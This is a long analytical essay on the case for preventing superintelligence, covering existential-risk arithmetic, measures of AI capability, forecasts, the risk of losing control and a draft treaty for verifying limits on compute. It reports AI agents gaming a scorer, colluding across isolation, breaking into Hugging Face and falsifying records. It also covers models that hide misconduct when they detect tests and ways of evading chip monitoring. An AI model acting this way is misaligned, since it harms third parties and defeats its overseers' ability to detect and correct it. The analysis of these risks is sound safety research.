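Bostrom gave the best-known argument for putting existential risk first in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). He proposes a rule called maxipok, which is to maximize the chance of an "OK outcome," meaning any future without an existential catastrophe. He argues that people trying to do good impartially should follow this rule because the future could hold so many lives. Even if humanity never left Earth, a population of one billion lasting another billion years would mean about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

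With these figures, the $10 trillion measure becomes a bargain, because it would save 10¹⁰ expected lives at $1,000 each. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save someone from malaria.

Bostrom's maxipok rule fits a conditional prohibition better than a permanent ban. He counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, so if people needed superintelligence to realise most of that potential, never building it could be one.

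The case for preventing extinction can rest on the lives of people already born. One percentage point of extinction risk is about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. At $5,000 a life, the price of saving lives with bed nets, removing that one point would be worth $400 billion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave human-level AI a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. If that figure is right, a policy that removed a fifth of the danger would lower the risk by one percentage point and prevent those 80 million expected deaths.

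The 5% figure is a guess by people with no track record of predicting extinctions, and the calculation leaves out people who might die waiting for medicines that superintelligence could have discovered. But even a risk several times smaller would justify a very large effort. This argument is also harder to dismiss than Bostrom's, because governments already use the same reasoning for vaccines and flood defences.

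### Tiny probabilities and very large numbers

Bostrom's reasoning can justify almost anything if the future is large enough. If the future held 10⁵² people, as some writers suppose it might, a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving them would be worth a trillion lives in expectation, far more than are alive today. Philosophers call letting such tiny chances decide what to do "fanaticism". One way to avoid this is to put an upper limit on how good the future can be. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that the best choice today could then depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens had lived, which seems absurd.

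Supporters of prevention can reply that the risk from AI isn't tiny. Hinton has called 10% within 20 years a reasonable number, and on another occasion put the risk above 50%. This answers only part of the objection, because a large risk doesn't mean that any particular policy will change it much. A worldwide ban that states complied with might reduce the risk by several percentage points, while a bill with almost no chance of passing might reduce it by a millionth of a percentage point. Someone who defends the bill by multiplying that reduction by 10¹⁶ lives is again relying on a tiny probability.

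The philosopher David Thorstad accepts Bostrom's moral assumptions but disputes his arithmetic. Surviving this century doesn't guarantee a billion years, because humanity must also survive every later century. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk to about two in a million per century or less. Many people who work on existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

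In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a simple model in which each century is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, and lowering this century's risk by an amount *f* is worth *fv*/*r*. With *r* at 20% and Bostrom's population of one billion, the $10 trillion measure would save about 5,000 lives, at $2 billion each, instead of 10¹⁰. A more pessimistic estimate of *r* reduces the number further, because there are fewer expected future lives to save.

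The long-term case is stronger if the danger is temporary. Suppose the 20% risk lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth 16 centuries of human life, according to *High risk, low reward*. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting safety, such as growing wisdom or wealth, unconvincing, but sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the danger. That is a big omission for superintelligence, because a system under human control might protect us from many later risks. This would make it much more valuable to get through the next few decades safely, but it would also be a reason to build such a system eventually.

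Others think Thorstad is too confident about the distant future. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity either very likely or very unlikely to survive a billion years. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) also disputes Thorstad's conclusion in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Even a modest chance of lasting safety greatly increases the expected number of lives saved. If there is a 1% chance that the risk soon falls almost to zero, the $10 trillion measure saves around 100 million expected lives, at $100,000 each. Bed nets save lives far more cheaply, but rich countries spend well over $100,000 per life to save their own citizens.

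Thorstad's own revision of a published biosecurity estimate has a similar result. Under one set of assumptions, the original estimate was that a $250 billion programme to prevent deadly pandemics would save a year of life for $18 to $50. Thorstad added a 20% risk of extinction per century and assumed that the programme would help only in this century, which raised the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000. Malaria nets save a year of life for far less, but many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. The corrections greatly weaken the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than anything else, but they don't change the estimate of 80 million expected deaths among people now alive.

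### Futures that are neither catastrophic nor good

MacAskill and Assadi object to maxipok for a different reason. They imagine that terrorists can make weapons capable of killing everyone, and that a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%. But the government would also entrench authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. Under maxipok, the world government is the better choice, even though the expected value of the future would be higher without it. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* gives a shorter version of their case.

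*Beyond Existential Risk* expresses the trade-off as a formula. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if we do avoid it, with *b* for doing nothing and *x* for acting. The change in expected value is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the change in how good a surviving future would be. If the future on our present course is worth 1 when it goes well, the world government adds 0.01 through the first part and subtracts 0.05 through the second, which maxipok doesn't count.

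That would be harmless if almost every possible future were either excellent or nearly worthless, as Bostrom has suggested. This could happen if civilisations that were good enough gradually converged on the best way to live. MacAskill and Assadi doubt it, because a permanent dictator might learn what was right and not care, or groups with different values might divide up space and each keep its share forever. They also think AI could make laws and institutions almost impossible to change, so choices with results far less serious than a catastrophe could have effects that last as long.

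One reply on the Effective Altruism Forum is that *Against Maxipok* refutes a stronger rule than Bostrom proposed. Bostrom called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. This reply defends Bostrom's proposal, but not the view that governments should follow the rule strictly.

The criticism is compatible with delaying superintelligence. MacAskill and Assadi suggest international agreements or limits on compute as ways to give humanity more time to think. In their example, whether a ban is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the risk. If a ban cut the risk of existential catastrophe from 10% to zero but made the future 5% worse, the expected value of the future would be 0.95 with the ban and 0.90 without it. If the original risk were 2%, the same ban would do more harm than good. Supporters of prevention therefore need a fair estimate of the danger, and they need to keep the institutions that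 enforce a ban from becoming authoritarian.

### Whether prevention distracts from present harms

Many critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes this as a worry about finite talent, funding and attention. Some critics also suspect AI companies' motives. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the warnings of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in those companies.

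In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that governments could in theory address the risks of both superintelligence and existing AI, but that limited time and political capital often force them to choose. In 2023, for example, the White House negotiated voluntary commitments that applied only to models more powerful than any then available, which left companies with few obligations for the products they were already selling. O'Shaughnessy also feared that treating AI as a security issue would move decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups are not represented. Later progress has undercut O'Shaughnessy's doubts about whether AI would keep improving, but these points don't depend on those doubts.

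In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence for one common version of the distraction argument, in which fear of extinction feeds hype and investment. Investment in generative AI did rise sharply in 2023, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the growing fear. Uuk works for FLI, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, so the paper isn't wholly disinterested.

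Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms, in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophe, while others read about present harms or benefits, or saw no headlines. Those who read about catastrophe generally rated AI as more capable of causing one, but they did not consistently worry less about present harms. In one experiment they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but a larger follow-up found no such drop.

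These results suggest that people can worry about more than one thing at a time, but a legislature can take up far fewer issues than a citizen can worry about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Experts also disagree about which risks most deserve that attention. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, only 26.8% put weapons and cyberattacks among their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030, and no other risk was chosen more often. Superintelligence may have ranked lower because the period was short, since some experts don't expect it by 2030.

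The objection defeats strict priority for prevention, under which people facing discrimination by an algorithm today might wait forever for help. It is much weaker if prevention gets a large but limited weight, because governments can pursue several aims at once and some of the work overlaps. *Mind the Gap!* notes that researchers in both camps want to understand how models reach their outputs and to keep humans in charge of complex systems. An inspector with access to a model could test it for both bias and hacking ability in the same visit.

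## How soon superintelligence could come and whether it could be controlled

The argument for prevention starts from two factual claims, that someone could build superintelligence within years and that nobody knows how to control it. The evidence on timing is mostly how fast existing models are improving, especially at the research that produces better AI.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a smooth curve to the decline:

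*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model finishes a task that takes a person time *t*, *b* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish in ten minutes a job that would take an engineer most of a day.

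The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. If that rate continued, the horizon would be nearly seven working weeks in late 2027 and more than a working year in late 2028.

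The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for the model Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR (2026). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The growth rate itself could still be wrong if METR timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

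A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

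A more serious limitation is that most of these tasks have answers a computer can check, so developers can train models on them by rewarding success automatically. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, probably for this reason. Progress on judgement is harder to measure. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models did reach "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it a year earlier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A superintelligence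 would have to be better than people at this kind of work too, including deciding which research is worth doing.

### How agents do on real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks assigned by the company's own researchers. In October, agents working without help finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes. The models' improvement would look larger than it was if researchers had learned what agents do well and given them more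 of it, and smaller if growing trust had led researchers to assign harder work.

Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures gives a horizon of a little over two hours, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the horizon on real work doubled roughly every five months. The length of task that agents finish 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These numbers are rough because each curve is fitted to only two data points, but they suggest that agents have improved much more at occasionally finishing long tasks than at reliably finishing short ones.

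*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) bases a wider criticism on this gap. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), Naam puts the real-work horizon at 80% reliability at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam seems right that people should not read METR's horizons as the length of job an office could hand over to AI. But some real tasks may be impossible or badly described, as Naam discusses, and a new employee given the same brief instructions might also fail at them. The gap also matters less for forecasts of the next ten years than for forecasts of the next two. If the real-work horizon kept doubling every five months, it would reach today's METR figure in about a year and a half.

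### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, it could advance much faster than forecasts based on past progress. The three leading companies have published different accounts of how much of this research AI already does.

Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capabilities had kept rising steadily. The company attributed an unusually strong new model to more compute and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

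Anthropic's progress appears to have accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential company data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the difference. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

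A small experiment gives some independent support. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with one of two Claude models, released a few months apart, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task on which success was easy to measure.

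Even a large speed-up wouldn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links. Better models must supply more research labour, that labour must increase the total research effort even if compute for experiments is scarce, and the extra effort must produce better models. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months to develop. If each generation needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the next three take 9 months, just under 7 and about 5, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. If each needs three times as much work, the next two take 18 months and 27, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

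Nobody has measured these ratios well enough to know which case applies. Davidson concluded from METR's assessment that AI would automate its own research much sooner than expected, but became only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion, because a shortage of compute could still be a bottleneck. METR (2026) thought Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

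### Forecasts

In late November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for, roughly, AI that can do the cognitive tasks an ordinary person can, which is well short of superintelligence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more.

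The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and their forecast was later still, with even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. But a similar survey only a year earlier had produced a date of 2060.

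Forecasters can also overreact to a single result. In January 2026 Cotra's median guess was that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after one model performed strongly, Cotra thought this guess was much too low. In November METR published a figure of 27 hours, close to the original guess, although METR had changed the tasks in between.

Governments don't need to know which forecaster is right to accept that someone could build superintelligence within years. Erdil, one of the more sceptical forecasters here, still gives a 20% chance within about two years, which is high for something this consequential. The evidence doesn't support treating a particular year as a deadline. AI could also progress more slowly, mastering tasks with checkable results long before it has the judgement to run a company or a laboratory.

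### Why control might fail

The theoretical case that people would lose control begins with training, which rewards behaviour and doesn't select directly for the aim behind it. A model may therefore have learned to get a passing score by whatever means work, and developers might discover this only once it was capable enough to cheat. If its aim is long-term, MIRI's reasoning applies, and the system would do better by avoiding shutdown and gaining resources. It would only need to recognise that staying on is useful, and wouldn't have to fear death or love power.

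A misaligned system could behave well while it was weak. Suppose it would achieve a tenth of its aims by cooperating, all of them by taking control, and none if it tried to take control and failed. Trying would be its better option only when its chance of success exceeded 10%. Until then, it would act just like an aligned system, and its developers would learn little from years of good behaviour. If it could also recognise tests, it could behave well during them and misbehave only when nobody could stop it.

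Engineers normally correct hidden faults after a failure, as when a bridge collapses and the next one is designed better. But a superintelligence that escaped control might prevent people from trying again, so the method of control would have to work the first time, on a system more capable than any the developers had tested it on.

The claim that such a system would resist shutdown is probably the most doubtful part of the argument. A model trained to answer one question and stop gains little from surviving afterwards, and developers might train systems to accept correction even when it interferes with a system's task. But companies want agents that pursue open-ended goals for months, because those are worth more. Nobody has shown whether a trained willingness to accept shutdown would hold in a system much more capable than its trainers, so the argument is stronger as a reason to demand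 evidence than as a prediction.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence so far of AI agents behaving in ways their developers did not intend comes from an OpenAI test in July 2026. From 8 July, the company ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests their ability to break into software. Some tasks were accidentally impossible to complete. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They looked for a general way to trick the program that would score them. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

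The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, connected it to the attack the next day and made it public on 21 July.

METR concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. Within hours, they had discovered how to produce the correct answers, but they wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built a check for this, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

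The investigators found that the agents were surprisingly organised. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside what OpenAI had asked of them and joined anyway. They also worked hard to hide what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small in scale.

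METR's account has important limits. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and could redact their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR also acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions. It still stands by its findings, and most of these limits seem more likely to have made METR miss misconduct than report misconduct that didn't happen.

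The incident strongly supports the claim that training can produce agents that pursue a score instead of the task their developers intended. It gives weaker support to the claim about resources, because the agents sought access and help they weren't supposed to have in order to score better on a test that would soon end. Activity fell sharply once many of their runs had stopped. This was not a loss of control in the sense used here, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down.

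### How newer models behave in tests

Later tests of Anthropic's models are more encouraging. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

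But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic said makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The 3.1% figure could therefore reflect a model that is better behaved in general, one that behaves better when it suspects a test, or some of each.

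A model can notice that it is being tested without cheating, just as a student can answer an exam honestly. If it suspects a test as often in ordinary use as it does in tests, its suspicions may even make it behave well in ordinary use. The danger comes from a model that can tell tests from ordinary use and behaves worse in ordinary use.

Running more tests may not catch a misaligned model that behaves well only when it detects a test. If the model failed to detect a random 4% of tests, 100 tests would have a more than 98% chance of catching it (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). But its failures would probably not be random. A scenario that offers an easy escape from the laboratory looks much more like a test than a request to tidy a spreadsheet does, so the model might detect every test of the behaviour that matters most.

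### Why people read the same evidence differently

People who expect loss of control see the Hugging Face attack as an early version of what they predicted. Agents with limited abilities cooperated, deceived and broke into another company, and their makers took 11 days to notice. More capable agents would presumably do all of this better. The failures continued after OpenAI knew about the problem. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour, and that California has sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped test environments.

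Sceptics attribute the attack to a more ordinary cause. OpenAI told agents to break into software, gave some of them impossible tasks, and failed to isolate them properly. The agents then did roughly what they had practised, and METR's explanation does not require them to have had a lasting wish for power. Better isolation and fewer impossible tasks would plausibly have prevented the attack. People who see AI as a normal technology, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect society to deal with such failures much as it has dealt with those of earlier technologies.

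People can take the incident seriously and still be optimistic about control. Investigators could reconstruct much of what happened because the agents wrote out their reasoning in words people can read. The fall from 39% to about 3% in Anthropic's tests suggests that developers can train models out of a dangerous habit within months. OpenAI shifted staff into safety work, and contributions in that area rose by 77% between January and September. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve the problem, since few customers want an agent that breaks into other firms. Developers could also approach superintelligence gradually, using each generation of models to help study and supervise the next. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants AI development to proceed more slowly but opposes a general pause, believes companies can build powerful AI safely.

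This is a good argument that control of ordinary agents will improve, but it is weaker for superintelligence. Developers can correct only the failures they notice, and training against visible misconduct might also teach a model to hide it. Improvement also has to outpace growing use. If agents misbehaved a tenth as often but companies gave them ten times as many tasks, the number of incidents would stay the same, and each could be more serious if the agents were more capable. The case for optimism depends largely on whether supervision would keep improving once a system was better at deceiving its supervisors than they were at detecting deception, and today's models provide little direct evidence on that.

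There is little dispute, even among developers, that nobody yet has a reliable way to control a superintelligence. OpenAI has written that developers should release one only once they can reliably align and control it, and that this "requires more technical work". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He also called for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by building systems that are safe by design. The main dispute is whether any method will be ready in time.

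### What the probability estimates are worth

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary widely. MIRI puts it above 90%, while Hinton has given figures of 10% and more than 50%. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Yann LeCun, who like Hinton is a pioneer of neural networks, has reportedly put the risk below 0.01%.

Some of these people are answering different questions. MIRI's estimate assumes that governments fail to respond, while anyone giving an overall probability has to factor in the response they expect. A person might say 5% because they are confident that governments will intervene, so it would be circular to cite that figure as a reason for governments not to intervene.

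Surveys reach more people, but their results may depend on how the questions are worded. Grace and colleagues asked one group of AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group how likely the same outcome was to happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10%. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because the first question covers every way AI could cause that outcome. Part of the difference may be chance, but it suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and reacted to the wording. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer, although people who work on AI have reasons to play down its dangers.

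Averaging doesn't produce a reliable number either. Suppose one expert says 90% and another says 0.01%. The ordinary average is about 45%. Another standard method, taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives a probability of about 3%. We can't tell from the estimates alone which method to use.

These estimates still show that many people who understand AI well do not regard the danger as negligible, and readers can use them to check whether someone's policy fits their stated beliefs. Someone who gives a 25% chance of disaster but opposes all regulation, for example, would need to explain why. But the estimates are too imprecise for fine comparisons. In the earlier example, a ban that made the future 5% worse was worthwhile at a 10% risk of catastrophe and harmful at 2%, and informed estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point.

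## How a ban would be enforced and checked

Governments that banned superintelligence would need a way to detect whether anyone was still building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for this, a draft treaty. It has the same training limits as the earlier draft on If Anyone Builds It, but a different governing council. The earlier draft would have a council of 15 states decide most questions by majority vote. The new council would start with only the US and China, which would have to agree on every new decision, and either could veto the technical staff who run the system.

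### What the draft would require

In Article I, each state promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and to stop anyone in its territory from doing so. States must also prevent activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it. They must support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against states outside the agreement.

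The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to show officials their code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² would be unrestricted. Existing models could have up to 10²³ operations of further training. These limits are low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train in 2024. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

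To enforce these limits, states would track AI chips. The draft measures chips against the H100, an Nvidia chip that AI companies have used widely since 2022. Anyone whose cluster exceeds 16 H100s in speed or memory would have to register it and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. States would also monitor the factories that make AI chips, and halt production wherever they could not track the output.

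The draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, help people train models outside monitored sites, or produce better AI chips. States would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited part of this research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

To catch cheats, states would use satellites and intelligence agencies, and would offer whistleblowers asylum. They could also request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site that the host must allow within 24 hours. But under the current draft, both the US and China would have to approve each inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The earlier draft required only a majority. If one country refused, the other would be suspicious and would have its own spies, but it still wouldn't know for certain what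 was in the building.

States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A member could leave only after giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters.

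### Why chips are the easiest part to control

AI progress depends on chips, data and algorithms. People can copy data and algorithms in seconds and hide them on a memory stick, but chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count nearly every new AI chip. Large clusters of chips also need a lot of electricity and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that monitors could account for computing power less intrusively than for other resources, such as electricity or algorithms.

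Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Most of these chips are probably doing ordinary work in ordinary data centres, but a secret project would need only a small share of them.

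### What a hidden cluster could do

An H100 can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second in the draft's standard number format. Training in a less precise format roughly doubles that speed, but a cluster typically achieves only about half of its theoretical maximum, so the two effects roughly cancel out. A thousand H100s therefore perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second and would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Newer chips are faster. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips is equivalent to about 18 H100s, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). About 56 of these servers would also reach the limit in 12 days, and even one would be large enough to need registration.

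| Cluster size in H100s | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | As much power as a small city |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Large cooling towers |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Chillers like those on a hospital roof |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Almost nothing, as it fits in a shipping container |
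| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | As much power as about 20 US homes |

Satellites are good at detecting only the largest clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every one in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four that used less. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and a cluster of that size would exceed the limit in about a day or less.

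Article V of the draft gives states 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, but in an appendix Scher and colleagues expect registering the smallest ones to take two years. A cluster of 100 H100s could finish a forbidden training run within those 120 days.

### Splitting a training run between small sites

Developers can also spread one training run over many sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends the others a compressed summary of the changes over an ordinary internet connection. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated such runs with no site faster than 16 H100s and a time limit of two years. Passing 10²⁴ operations would take two sites with about $1.6 million of hardware in total. Passing 10²⁵ would take 34 sites and $31 million, and 10²⁶ would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. The draft would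 forbid all of these runs because it treats chips that work together as one cluster, but enforcing it would require someone to detect that the chips were working together.

The biggest of these runs would produce weaker models than their size suggests. With so many sites, the copies of the model drift apart, and the limited memory at each site forces the developer to train a small model for too long. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model no better than an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about that much compute for GPT-4, released in 2023, although better training methods would now get much more out of the same compute. A developer could therefore use this method to go slightly over the draft's limit cheaply, but reaching the scale of the best current models would be extremely expensive.

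Rahman also recommends limiting the memory of an unregistered cluster, and the current draft sets the limit at 1,280 gigabytes. That would rule out the 34-site plan, in which each site could have up to 2,304 gigabytes. But 16 H100s have exactly 1,280 gigabytes, so the two-site plan would still work.

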